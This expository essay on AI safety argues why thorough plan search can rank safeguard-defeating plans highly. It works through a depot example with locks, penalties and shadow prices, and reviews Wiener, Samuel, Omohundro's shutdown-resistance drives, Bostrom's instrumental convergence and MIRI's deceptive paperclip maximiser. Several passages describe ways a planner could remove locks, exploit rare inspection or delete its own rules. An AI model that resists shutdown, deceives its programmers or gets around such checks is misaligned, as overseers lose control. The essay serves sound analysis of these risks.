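# Why a thorough search for plans can turn up ways around safeguards

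## Planners, plans and safeguards

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out what to do by predicting the results of possible actions before taking any of them. A planner is any process that generates candidate plans, scores them by their predicted results and picks from the best. Chess programs, route finders, robot controllers and factory scheduling software all fit this definition, and a planner does not need to resemble a mind. A planner's plan space is the set of all plans it could in principle represent.

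People who run planners usually put safeguards around them. A safeguard is a mechanism that limits, monitors, corrects or stops the planner, such as a speed governor, a spending cap, an alarm or an operator with a switch. The limit a safeguard puts on what the planner can do or achieve is called a restriction. An argument in AI safety holds that a thorough search for plans will tend to turn up ways to disable safeguards, evade them or reshape them so that they no longer limit the planner. The suggested reason is that loosening a limit can raise the score under a great many different goals. When it does, a planner that ranks plans by score alone will rank plans that loosen the limit higher, even without malice.

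### How a planner chooses

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe most optimisation as a variant of one pattern: take a space of options and a function that gives each option a score, then choose an option that scores highly. For a planner, the options are plans, and the function combines a model that predicts what a plan would lead to with a rule that turns the prediction into a score.

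The cross-entropy method is a common way to plan movements by search. The planner draws a pool of random action sequences, runs each through its predictive model, and scores the predicted outcomes. It keeps the best few, shifts its random draws towards them, and repeats. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses this method with a model that learns from images. In its experiments, the planner draws 300 sequences per round and keeps the best 30, for 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 plans for one choice. It then acts on the mean of the final distribution, which may not be a plan it scored. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) adds a rule to this loop for deciding whether to keep refining or act.

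How a planner ranks a plan depends on its model as well as on the world. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of methods that use predictive models, points out that the predictions of a one-step model can drift far from the truth when each prediction becomes the input to the next for many steps. Partly for this reason, many planners carry out only the beginning of the plan they choose. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the planner takes the first action of its best plan, observes the result, and searches again from there.

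### The depot

Suppose a depot ships solvent and ordinary freight. Each day a scheduling program, the planner, chooses to ship *x* tonnes of solvent and *y* tonnes of freight. Solvent earns 3 points a tonne and freight earns 2, so the day's score is 3*x* + 2*y*. The loading bay can handle 4 tonnes a day, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4. The people who run the depot have also set a safety limit of 2 tonnes of solvent a day, *x* ≤ 2, because fumes build up in the bay, but the score does not account for fumes.

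With the limit in force, the best plan uses the whole solvent allowance and fills the rest of the bay with freight (*x* = 2, *y* = 2), for a score of 10. Without the limit, the best plan fills the whole bay with solvent (*x* = 4, *y* = 0), for a score of 12, because each tonne switched from freight to solvent adds one point.

If the program uses only whole tonnes, there are 15 possible day plans. The two that score highest, at 12 and 11, both break the limit, and the best plan within the limit comes third.

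### Horizon, breadth and depth

Researchers usually write a planner's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions (what the planner can do in each), a rule giving the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward, which is a number the planner receives at each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that still matters. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward. In the depot, an action is a choice of *x* and *y*, the reward is the day's score, and the state must record, among other things, whether the limit is in force.

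The horizon is how far into the future results count towards the score. In one test, on a dataset of robot navigation, the planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) looks 8 steps, or two seconds, ahead, so anything that happens a minute later has no influence on which plan it chooses. The horizon can also be infinite, but then any steady reward adds up to an infinite total, which can't be used to compare plans. The usual remedy is discounting, as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) sets out. Discounting multiplies the reward at step *t* by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the depot's 10 points a day for ever come to 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and 12 points a day come to 120. A point that arrives in 20 days counts for about 0.12 of a point today, so discounting works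 much like a horizon with a gradual cutoff.

Breadth is how many candidate plans the search scores before it chooses one. In any sizeable problem, a planner scores only some of them. At the depot, there are 15 to the power 10, or about 577 billion, possible ten-day schedules in whole tonnes. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, follows about 1,600 lines of play, each roughly 200 moves long, before it makes one move. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* counts this as some 320,000 uses of the program's model, which still cover only a tiny part of the game.

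Depth is the number of specific steps a plan needs before it starts to earn points. Shipping solvent earns points the same day, but building an extra loading bay takes a permit, a builder and an inspection before it earns any. A random search is much less likely to hit on all three in the right order than to hit on shipping solvent. Planning textbooks often define the terms a little differently, with breadth as the number of actions the search tries from one state and depth as the number of steps it looks ahead.

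### Where a restriction can sit

The depot's managers can put their limit of 2 tonnes in the rules of the search, in the score, or in the world. The three options look the same on an ordinary day, when the planner ships 2 tonnes of each. They differ in what happens to plans that would break the limit.

A safeguard can be built into the search rules, so that the program generates only plans with *x* at most 2 and never scores the plan worth 12. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a module that does this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. At every step, the module removes the unsafe actions from the list of available ones and passes on the rest, which creates a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this masking in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its protection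 is only as good as the test that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones. Their version of the test may reject some safe actions but never passes an unsafe one. That guarantee needs a model that covers everything relevant to safety, so the method does not apply where nobody has such a model.

**In the score.** The program scores every plan but subtracts a penalty of *p* points for each tonne of solvent above the limit. Each excess tonne earns one extra point, so with a penalty of 0.5 the plan that uses 4 tonnes of solvent still scores highest, with 11 points against 10. With a penalty of 2 that plan scores only 8, and the planner keeps to the limit. The turning point, *p* = 1, is the limit's shadow price, which is the gain in the best reachable score from loosening the limit by one unit. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) gives the general condition that a penalty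 can replace the constraint if its factor exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, another name for a shadow price. Builders rarely know that number in advance. If they guess too low, the planner breaks the limit, and if they guess far too high, the computation can become unstable.

The shape of the penalty matters too. A builder might prefer a smooth one, such as ρ(*x* − 2)² for excess solvent, because smooth functions are easier to optimise. The planner's best choice is then *x* = 2 + 1/(2ρ), which is 2.1 tonnes for ρ = 5 and 2.01 for ρ = 50. Raising ρ brings the shipment closer to the limit, but it always stays slightly above. This is an instance of the general result in *CSPO* (2026) that smooth penalties typically match the constraint exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. Another method raises the penalty automatically while violations stay too high. *Should Service Requirements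 Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, notes that this constrains the average violation but not the violation at any single step. If the depot limited its average shipment this way, the planner could ship 4 tonnes of solvent on Monday and none on Tuesday.

A penalty deters less when it is applied only some of the time. Suppose the penalty is 100 points but an inspector notices the excess only one day in a hundred. The expected penalty is 1 point, so shipping 4 tonnes is worth 11 and still beats 10. To deter it, the managers would have to raise the penalty above 200, or above 2,000 if the inspector noticed only one day in a thousand. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through their architecture, gives a counterexample showing that for any finite penalty, a small enough chance of violation leaves the forbidden action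 optimal. A builder who knew the smallest chance that could arise could choose a large enough penalty, but the paper adds that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically hard to work with. It concludes that hard limits belong in the system's architecture and not in its reward.

**In the world.** The managers leave the program alone and fit the solvent store with a lock that releases at most 2 tonnes a day. The planner can now generate and score a plan to ship 4 tonnes, but a good model predicts that only 2 will come out and half the bay will stand idle, so the plan scores 6. As long as the lock works, the best plan still scores 10. The table gives the scores of three plans for the day under each arrangement.

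| Where the limit sits | 2 solvent, 2 freight | 3 solvent, 1 freight | 4 solvent, no freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Search rules | 10 | never scored | never scored |
| Score, penalty of 0.5 per excess tonne | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Score, penalty of 2 per excess tonne | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| World, lock working | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| World, lock not working | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The last two rows describe the same program with the same score. Only the state of the lock differs, and carrying out a plan can change only states. In a Markov decision process, the available actions and the reward are part of the problem's definition and stay fixed while the planner acts. A lock, a monitor or a person with a switch is part of the state. So a plan that runs over several days can include a step after which the lock no longer holds, and the planner will count up to 12 points for each day after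 that step. The planner doesn't need a goal concerning locks to do this, because it compares the total for this plan with the total for leaving the lock alone, just as it compares the totals for solvent and freight.

A planner can alter a safeguard in its environment only if one of its available actions affects that safeguard. The heating study also tests a filter that replaces each command with the nearest one that a model predicts will meet the requirement, and it counts this filter as part of the environment. A planner whose only actions are heating and cooling commands cannot alter the filter, but the same planner might be able to if it also had access to the building's maintenance system.

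In practice, safeguards often depend partly on things outside the program. A search rule might be "no more than 2 tonnes unless the manager has signed a waiver". The rule is in the program, but the waiver is signed outside it, so a plan can include getting it signed. A penalty that depends on a gauge has a similar weakness, because the score follows the gauge's reading even if the reading doesn't match what the solvent is doing.

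Demski and Garrabrant raise the further difficulty that a real agent is part of its environment, whereas standard theory treats it as standing outside, like a player in front of a video game. If the depot's program runs on a computer that its own plans can affect, those plans could change the files that hold its search rules and its score. Deleting a penalty of 2 points per tonne from tomorrow's score would gain nothing, because today's search would still value tomorrow's shipments by today's score, which includes the penalty. But deleting a search rule could raise the total. Today's score deducts nothing for 4 tonnes of solvent, so if the model predicts what tomorrow's search would choose without the rule, the deletion is worth 2 points a day.

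### Ranking and carrying out

The question here is whether plans that get past a safeguard rank near the top when a planner searches broadly. Even if they do, a particular system may not carry one out. Its search may be too narrow to generate the plan. A planner that averages its best candidates may act on something milder than any of them, and one that searches again after every action will drop a long plan halfway if the next search ranks it lower. A person may also read the plan and refuse it.

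A plan's rank still matters, because a planner's last step picks from the top of the list, and better search is better at finding the plans that belong there. Rank is also easier to check than what a system would do. Given a plan space, a score and a model of the depot, anyone can work out where the plans that defeat the lock would rank, whereas finding out what a particular system would do requires studying that system.

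## State the argument and its six assumptions

In May 1960, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, which many took to mean that people could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing. His counterexample was an IBM checkers program that learned from past games how much weight to give to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

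Wiener worried most about speed. A machine can act faster than people can follow, so its operators may have a working off switch and still not know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. He also described a factory run by a program that maximises bottle output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

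The factory has a badly chosen score, and its off switch doesn't help because the owner is too late to use it, but the program does nothing to the switch. Wiener came closer to the claim about safeguards when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He did not explain how a machine's intelligence would undermine its obedience.

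### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Apart from rare malfunctions, he writes, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

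Samuel knew better than anyone how his program came to beat him, and he saw no mystery in it because every move followed from rules he had written. If a machine does only what its instructions lead to, people who dislike the result can change the instructions, and a program with no instruction that touches the off switch will leave it alone. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and by then he could point to two decades in which computers had done a great deal of useful work.

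A defender of the claim can accept nearly all of this. Nobody at the depot instructs the program to ship 4 tonnes of solvent, but without the limit, that plan follows from its other instructions. Suppose the program can also issue maintenance orders, and its model includes the lock on the solvent store. Then a plan that starts by ordering the lock's removal can follow from the same instructions. It would be a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, even though the manager might never have thought of it. Samuel's argument establishes where the plan came from, but not that anyone foresaw it or would have approved it, since people usually run a search because they don't know the answer beforehand.

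Wiener had conceded part of Samuel's case. He allowed that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but objected that this could be long after the machine had finished. So they differed mainly over whether people can work out what their instructions imply in time to intervene. The answer depends on the machine and the size of its plan space.

Samuel's wording also fits some later systems less well than it fitted his own. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes how developers now train AI systems by trial and error, reinforcing whatever works, until the system is good at a task and nobody knows much about how or why. The developers specify the training procedure, but not the rules by which the trained system gets from one aim to another, which were the rules Samuel found reassuring. Still, it is fair to ask, as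 Samuel's reply does, that anyone who predicts a machine will get past a safeguard derive this from how the machine works, without giving it a will of its own.

### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, offered such a derivation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagines a chess-playing robot and argues that "without special precautions, it will resist being turned off". The robot can't play chess when it is off, so if it chooses actions by how much good chess they lead to, a plan in which someone switches it off scores worse than a similar plan in which nobody does. This requires no built-in instinct for self-protection. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

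In Wiener's factory, the off switch fails because a person uses it too late. In Omohundro's example, the switch affects the predicted score, which can lead the search to favour plans that keep people away from it.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper, applies the same reasoning to other safeguards. Suppose the builders put operating-system barriers around a system's code to keep the system from rewriting it. Omohundro argues that if rewriting the code would serve the system's goals, the system will treat the barriers as "problems to solve". If the builders instead give it an aversion to changing its own code, it might create other programs to do the forbidden computations. He says there are "a million ways to get around constraints", and the talk supports this claim about the number of such plans with a couple of examples. The claim may be true of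 a system that can write arbitrary software, but it is false of a simple system such as a thermostat.

Some safeguards correct a machine by changing its goal, and these run into a similar problem. If someone made the chess robot value checkers too, it would play less chess, so the change would be a loss by its present goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, describes exceptions. For example, a very poor system might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals because refusing would serve its present goals even less. The 2008 talk mentions others, including a system that adopts a desire for revenge that would set back its other goals if acted on, and lets others see it to deter attacks.

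Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarizes the argument: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, you should try to avoid being turned off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this easily, and that people in his early audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it. The sentence is short partly because it leaves out three assumptions: that the robot's goal covers future games, that the robot's model includes the switch, and that some action available to the robot would protect it.

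### Means that serve many ends

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most widely used form. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) first argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. We can therefore infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict what it will pursue as a means to them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow sums up the position as humility about a superintelligence's ends without humility about its means.

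Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. This prediction also requires agents to recognise that the values would help them achieve their goals. Bostrom says that this becomes more likely as intelligence increases, other things being equal, and he mostly discusses an agent that reasons far better than any human.

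The five convergent values he discusses are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. Getting past safeguards is not on the list, but it can serve one of these values, depending on the safeguard. An off switch threatens self-preservation, a correction to the final goal would change that goal, and a spending cap limits the resources that can be acquired. A speed governor on a machine whose goal doesn't benefit from speed threatens none of the five, so the thesis gives no reason to expect the machine to try to get around it.

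Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that filing a tax return serves many human goals, though nobody has a drive to do it. He is also more cautious than Omohundro about how far intelligence makes an agent consistent. Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, which holds that an agent whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some score. Agents that fall short can waste resources by their own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to find and fix such flaws in itself. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits them, and that consistency takes effort. The dispute matters less for a planner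 as defined here, since a planner ranks plans by a score whether or not it came to do so by improving itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, states the claim more strongly. It traces the danger of advanced AI to orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the technical difficulty of giving such systems the right goals. Its standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that values only the number of paperclips. MIRI argues that such a system would try to gain control of resources, convince its programmers that it is friendly, and hide its real goals until it was almost certain to win. The safeguard in this example is the programmers' judgement, which the system gets around by deceiving them.

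MIRI also expects some of these behaviours to first appear only in very capable systems, so tests on weaker ones would miss them. Its conclusion is strong and hard to test because it assumes a system far smarter than people. Karnofsky's essay assumes less. He uses "aim" only in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aims for checkmate, by choosing moves that fit a plan for reaching it. He argues that not being turned off would probably help such a system achieve whatever it is aiming for, even if it has no malice.

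### Six assumptions

None of these texts lists every assumption the argument requires when the planner is less capable than a superintelligence. For any planner and any safeguard, the argument depends on six.

1. The restriction costs the planner something. The best score it could reach without the restriction is higher than the best score it can reach with it.
2. Getting past the safeguard pays within the horizon. The gains that arrive in time outweigh whatever it takes to get past, including the risk of failing.
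3. The goal gives the safeguard no weight of its own. The score deducts nothing for getting past it.
4. The planning method takes the restriction into account as something that can change. Its model predicts that some actions would loosen the restriction, and it counts what follows from this.
5. Plans that get past the safeguard lie within reach of the search. The planner can represent them, and the search can generate them.
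6. The search is wide enough, and such plans score high enough, for them to come out on top.

To see how the conclusion follows at the depot, suppose the program can issue a maintenance order that removes the lock but closes the bay for a day. The program plans ten days at once, without discounting. If it leaves the lock alone, it can earn at most 10 points a day, or 100 in total. If it orders the removal on the first day, it earns nothing that day and up to 12 points on each of the other nine, or 108 in total.

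By assumption 1, a day without the lock is worth more than a day with it, here 12 points against 10. By assumption 2, the extra 2 points on each of nine days outweigh the 10 points lost on the first. By assumption 3, the score counts only shipments, so nothing cancels the advantage. The best plan that removes the lock therefore scores higher than every plan that leaves it in place. By assumption 4, the same is true of the predicted scores, which the planner uses to rank plans. Any plan with a predicted score above 100 outranks every plan that leaves the lock alone, including those the search never generates, so the search needs to generate only one such plan. Assumption 5 makes this possible, and by assumption 6 the planner searches enough for it to happen, so the top-ranked plan removes the lock.

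The same steps apply to a planner whose goal has nothing to do with solvent, as long as the six assumptions still hold. Bostrom's thesis is a reason to think that assumptions 1 and 2 hold for a wide range of goals, and researchers have since proved theorems about when this is so in particular kinds of decision problem. Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" means much the same as assumption 3. Assumptions 4 to 6 get less attention in this literature, probably because it is mainly about reasoners so capable that these assumptions hold almost automatically, but whether they hold for a scheduling program is an open question.

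The six assumptions together are enough for the conclusion, but a planner can also get past a safeguard without them. For example, the depot's program might order some other repair, and the workers take the lock off to reach a pipe. The argument gives no reason to expect such an accident to become more likely as the search improves.

### Breaking the argument one assumption at a time

The assumptions build on one another, because if following a restriction has no downside, there is no gain from getting around it to weigh under assumption 2. Each case below therefore changes one thing at the depot, and undoing that change would make the conclusion follow again.

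Suppose the price of solvent falls until it earns only 1 point a tonne. The best day is now 4 tonnes of freight, for 8 points, with or without the lock. Ten days with the lock in place earn 80 points, while removing it takes a day and leaves a total of 72. Assumption 1 fails because the lock no longer restricts anything the planner would do. A modest goal doesn't guarantee that assumption 1 will fail. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it could get extra resources without giving anything up and had no better use for them, it could keep acquiring them to check again and again that it had made 32.

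If removing the lock again takes one day and the program plans only five days ahead, removal yields four days at 12 points, or 48, against 50 for leaving the lock alone, so assumption 2 fails. The two options tie at six days, and removal scores higher from seven days on. Discounting future points can also make leaving the lock alone the better option, but not when the loss from removing it also comes late. Bostrom makes this point about an agent deciding whether to send out another space probe in a hundred million years. Discounting from today shrinks both the probe's benefit and the resources needed to send it.

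The managers could also make the score deduct points for removing the lock. If the deduction is 10 points, the ten-day removal plan scores 98, which is below 100, and assumption 3 no longer holds. A deduction of 5 points would leave the plan at 103, and it would still rank first. The argument therefore requires only that the safeguard's weight in the score be small, and zero is the simplest case. The deduction also applies only to removing the lock, so a plan that got more solvent out some other way would lose no points. AI safety researchers call this difficulty the nearest unblocked strategy.

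For assumption 4, suppose the program's model treats the lock as a permanent feature of the building and predicts 2 tonnes of solvent a day whatever the maintenance crew does. It therefore predicts a score of 90 for the plan that removes the lock, from one lost day and nine ordinary ones, and the planner ranks that plan below leaving the lock alone. The plan would actually have scored 108, so a more accurate model would put the lock at risk.

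Assumption 5 fails at a depot where the program chooses only shipments and cannot issue maintenance orders. Its model may correctly predict what would happen if someone removed the lock, but none of the plans it can write would remove it. Samuel's reply fully holds here, provided that no sequence of shipments affects the lock.

Finally, suppose the program has its maintenance orders back but can score only 9,000 randomly drawn schedules before it chooses. Suppose also that one possible schedule in a million removes the lock and then ships enough to beat 100 points. The search would find one of these less than 1 percent of the time. Most schedules that remove the lock waste the opportunity, for instance by removing it on the ninth day or half-filling the bay afterwards, and score worse than a good schedule that leaves it alone. The program could write down the plan worth 108, but assumption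 6 fails because the search is too narrow to be likely to find that plan or anything close to it.

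## Work out what the restriction costs the planner

Assumption 1 is that the restriction lowers the best score the planner can reach. The direct way to check this is to solve the planner's problem with and without the restriction and compare the results. At the depot, the best score is 10 points a day with the safety limit and 12 without it, so the limit lowers the score by 2. But a real system may have hundreds of limits, and solving its problem even once can take a long time. A shortcut from optimisation theory is to solve the problem once with every limit in force, which also gives a shadow price for each limit. The shadow price estimates how much the best score would rise if that limit were loosened a little.

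### Replacing a limit with a charge

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) explains shadow prices for problems that minimise a cost. The depot maximises a score instead, which reverses some signs but changes nothing else.

Suppose the managers lift both limits and charge for them instead. The score loses λ points for each tonne of solvent above 2 and gains λ points for each tonne below 2. Bay space works the same way, with a charge or credit of μ points for each tonne above or below 4. The score after charges is

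L = 3*x* + 2*y* − λ(*x* − 2) − μ(*x* + *y* − 4).

Mathematicians call this expression the Lagrangian, and λ and μ its multipliers. Collecting the terms in *x* and *y* gives

L = (3 − λ − μ)*x* + (2 − μ)*y* + 2λ + 4μ.

If the charges are too low, shipping more always raises the score after charges, and if they are too high, the best plan is to ship nothing. With μ = 2 and λ = 1, both brackets are zero, so every plan has the same score after charges, 2 + 8 = 10.

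This proves that no plan within the limits can score above 10. A plan that respects both limits never incurs a charge and may earn a credit, so its real score is at most its score after charges, which is always 10. The plan with 2 tonnes of each reaches 10. Other charges also give upper bounds, but higher ones. With λ = 0 and μ = 3, for example, L = 12 − *y*, which shows only that no permitted plan can score above 12. The right multipliers give the lowest upper bound.

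### The price as a rate of gain

If the solvent limit is *u* tonnes instead of 2, the same charges give a ceiling of 8 + *u*, so each extra tonne allowed raises the ceiling by λ, which is 1 point. The best score rises with the ceiling until *u* = 4, when solvent fills the bay and a higher limit no longer helps.

| Solvent limit (tonnes) | Best plan | Best score | Gain from one more tonne of allowance |
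|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 solvent, 2 freight | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 solvent, 1 freight | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 solvent, no freight | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 solvent, no freight | 12 | 0 |

A tonne of solvent earns 3 points, but the shadow price is 1 because a shadow price measures the gain after the planner has rearranged the rest of its plan.

The multiplier captures this rearrangement without anyone working out how the plan changes. In Lee's derivation, the limit is *g*(*x*) ≤ *u*, the score is *f*(*x*), and the best plan, *x*\*(*u*), is assumed to use the whole allowance. As *u* rises, the score changes at a rate equal to the slope of *f* times the rate at which the plan moves. At the best plan, the slope of *f* equals λ times the slope of *g*, since otherwise some small change would raise the score without breaking the limit. The slope of *g* times the rate at which the plan moves equals 1, because *g*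 rises exactly as fast as *u* when the plan uses the whole allowance. The best score therefore rises at the rate λ, which is a case of the envelope theorem.

If the best plan leaves part of an allowance unused, loosening that limit slightly changes nothing, so its price is zero. For example, when the limit is 5 tonnes, the best plan ships only 4, so the price is zero. The price multiplied by the unused allowance is therefore zero for every limit, a rule known as complementary slackness. For the same reason, a limit has a price of zero if the planner's goal gives it no use for the thing being limited.

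Engineers call a limit active when the best plan reaches it, but an active limit need not be binding. In one of Lee's exercises, the planner wants to bring *x* as close as possible to 3 and may not exceed 3. The best plan sits on the limit, yet loosening the limit would not improve it. So the fact that a plan reaches a limit does not prove that the limit makes the plan any worse.

The depot example is also awkward when the limit is exactly 4 tonnes. Tightening the limit by a tonne loses a point, while loosening it gains nothing. Any λ from 0 to 1 then satisfies the conditions, and a solver may report any of these values. The incentive to get past the limit is measured by the gain from loosening it, which is zero here.

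### Large changes, lumps and switches

A shadow price is a rate at one point, and the rate can change as the limit moves. At the depot, the shadow price is 1 point per tonne and the bay can hold 2 tonnes more than the present limit allows, so multiplying them correctly gives a gain of 2 points from removing the limit. Raising the limit by 10 tonnes would also gain the planner only 2 points, although the same calculation predicts 10. Lee gives an example in which the rate changes gradually. The task is to minimise (*x* − 2)² with *x* at most 1, and the multiplier is 2. Loosening the bound by 0.01 lowers the minimum by 0.0199, close to the predicted 0.02, but loosening it by 1 lowers the minimum by 1, half the predicted 2.

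In both cases the price overstates the gain from a large change. It can't understate the gain when the problem is convex, meaning roughly that a blend of two permitted plans is also permitted and scores at least as well as the average of the two. This follows from the ceiling argument, since 8 + *u* remains a ceiling however far the managers raise the limit. So if a limit's price is zero in a convex problem, loosening that limit alone won't help, however far it is loosened.

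Without convexity, a shadow price of zero can be misleading. Suppose solvent leaves the depot only in full tankers of 2 tonnes each. With a limit of 2 tonnes, the planner can ship one tanker and score 10. Raising the limit to 3 gains nothing, because a second tanker doesn't fit, but raising it to 4 lifts the score to 12. The shadow price at 2 tonnes is therefore zero, even though removing the limit would add 2 points a day. Lee warns that in non-convex problems the multipliers may also belong to a plan that is only the best among its neighbours, or even to the worst plan, and are then not a reliable guide to the true optimum.

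Many safeguards, such as a stop switch, can't be loosened by degrees, so the only useful figure is the difference between the best scores with and without them. If the managers close the bay at random one day in twenty, regardless of what the planner does, the closures lower its score by an average of 0.5 points a day.

A switch can lower the planner's best score even if nobody ever presses it, so counting presses is a poor way to estimate its effect. Suppose there is no lock, but a supervisor closes the bay for the day as soon as a third tonne of solvent appears. A plan to ship 4 tonnes of solvent then earns only 6 points, so the best plan ships 2 tonnes of each product and the supervisor never has to act. The switch still lowers the best score from 12 points a day to 10.

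### Limits on averages

In many problems the limit applies to an expected total over time. Researchers model these as constrained Markov decision processes, which add one or more costs, each with a budget, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping each expected cost within its budget.

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts. Three cooperating agents choose which facts to gather, which chains of facts to follow, and what text to pass to a language model. They earn reward for correct answers and have separate budgets for edits to the collected facts, steps taken, and text selected. At each step, the method multiplies the amount used from each budget by that budget's multiplier and subtracts the results from the task reward. This turns the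 constrained problem into an ordinary one, in which the agents continue only if another fact is worth the penalty for gathering it. Operators can set either the budgets or the multipliers when the system runs, without retraining it.

Zhao and colleagues report that tightening the step budget made the system faster with little or no loss of accuracy. So the shadow price of a step was close to zero in the range they tested, and a planner with the same goal would have gained little from getting past the step limit.

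Training methods of this kind usually raise a penalty when the restricted quantity goes over its limit and lower it when the quantity falls below. At the depot, the penalty would hover around 1 while solvent shipments swung between 4 tonnes and none. Even a penalty of exactly 1 does not make the planner keep to a daily limit, because every plan that fills the bay is then equally good.

When a limit applies to an average, each further unit of budget is worth no more than the last, which makes the limit's price easier to trust. Suppose the planner tosses a coin once at the start to choose between the best policy for a budget of 2 tonnes and the best policy for a budget of 4. The expected total is 3 tonnes and the expected score is halfway between the two policies' scores, so the best score at a budget of 3 must be at least that good. Even with tankers, the depot could alternate between one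 tanker and two, averaging 3 tonnes and a score of 11. Stating the limit as an average raises its price from 0 to 1 without changing the tankers or the score. This reasoning assumes that the planner may choose at random between policies and that only the expected total counts, so it doesn't guarantee the same pattern for a limit that must hold every day.

### Several safeguards at once

Shadow prices change one limit while holding the others fixed. This matters for safeguards, because people often install several for the same purpose.

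Suppose the depot has both the lock on the solvent store and a rule in the program that allows only 2 tonnes of solvent a day. Removing either one alone gains nothing, because the other still applies, but removing both gains 2 points a day. The two prices must add up to 1, and that point can be divided between the lock and the rule in any proportion. Lee gives a similar example, with two redundant constraints and infinitely many valid pairs of multipliers. A solver might report a price of 1 for the lock and 0 for the rule, or the reverse, and someone who read only the zero could wrongly conclude that the constraint never affects the planner's score.

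Removing one safeguard can also make another start to limit the planner. Suppose the program has no solvent rule, but an alarm closes the bay if more than 3 tonnes of solvent goes out in a day. With the 2-tonne lock in place, the alarm doesn't affect the planner's score. If the lock fails, the planner ships 3 tonnes and scores 11, which is 1 point a day less than it would score without the alarm. Removing the lock alone gains 1 point, removing the alarm alone gains nothing, and removing both gains 2. To test assumption 1 for a group of safeguards, people need to compute the best score with each one removed in turn and with the whole group removed. Backup safeguards still help, because a plan that needed one step to get its gain now needs two.

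### When a price becomes an incentive

A shadow price measures what a planner would gain by loosening a limit, if it could. At the depot, an extra tonne of bay space would earn 2 points a day, and an extra tonne of solvent under the safety limit would earn 1. If the program can only choose shipments, neither shadow price affects what it does. If it can also order building work, it has a reason to extend the building, which people may not mind. It has a reason to remove the lock only if it can order that work too and the gain outweighs the cost and risk.

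The value of loosening the limit also doesn't depend on how it is loosened. A signed waiver from the manager and a broken lock have the same value to the planner if both let it ship 4 tonnes. Any difference between them has to come from the score, the cost of the action, or what the planner is able to do.

The points gained by loosening a limit by one unit can be compared only within the same score and in sensible units. Doubling every point value at the depot doubles the gain per unit for the safety limit without changing which plan ranks first. Measuring solvent in kilograms instead of tonnes divides the gain per unit by a thousand. The total gain from removing each restriction is more useful for comparing a solvent limit with an alarm or a switch.

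### Banks and the rules they work around

Banks offer a way to check whether costly restrictions are the ones that planners get around. A bank divides its funds among loans, bonds and cash to earn as much as it can within its legal and internal limits. When a limit becomes expensive, the bank can sometimes create a product that the limit doesn't cover. In the 1970s the economist William Silber proposed that much financial innovation starts this way, when a constraint becomes more costly to keep to or an outside change leaves the firm worse off.

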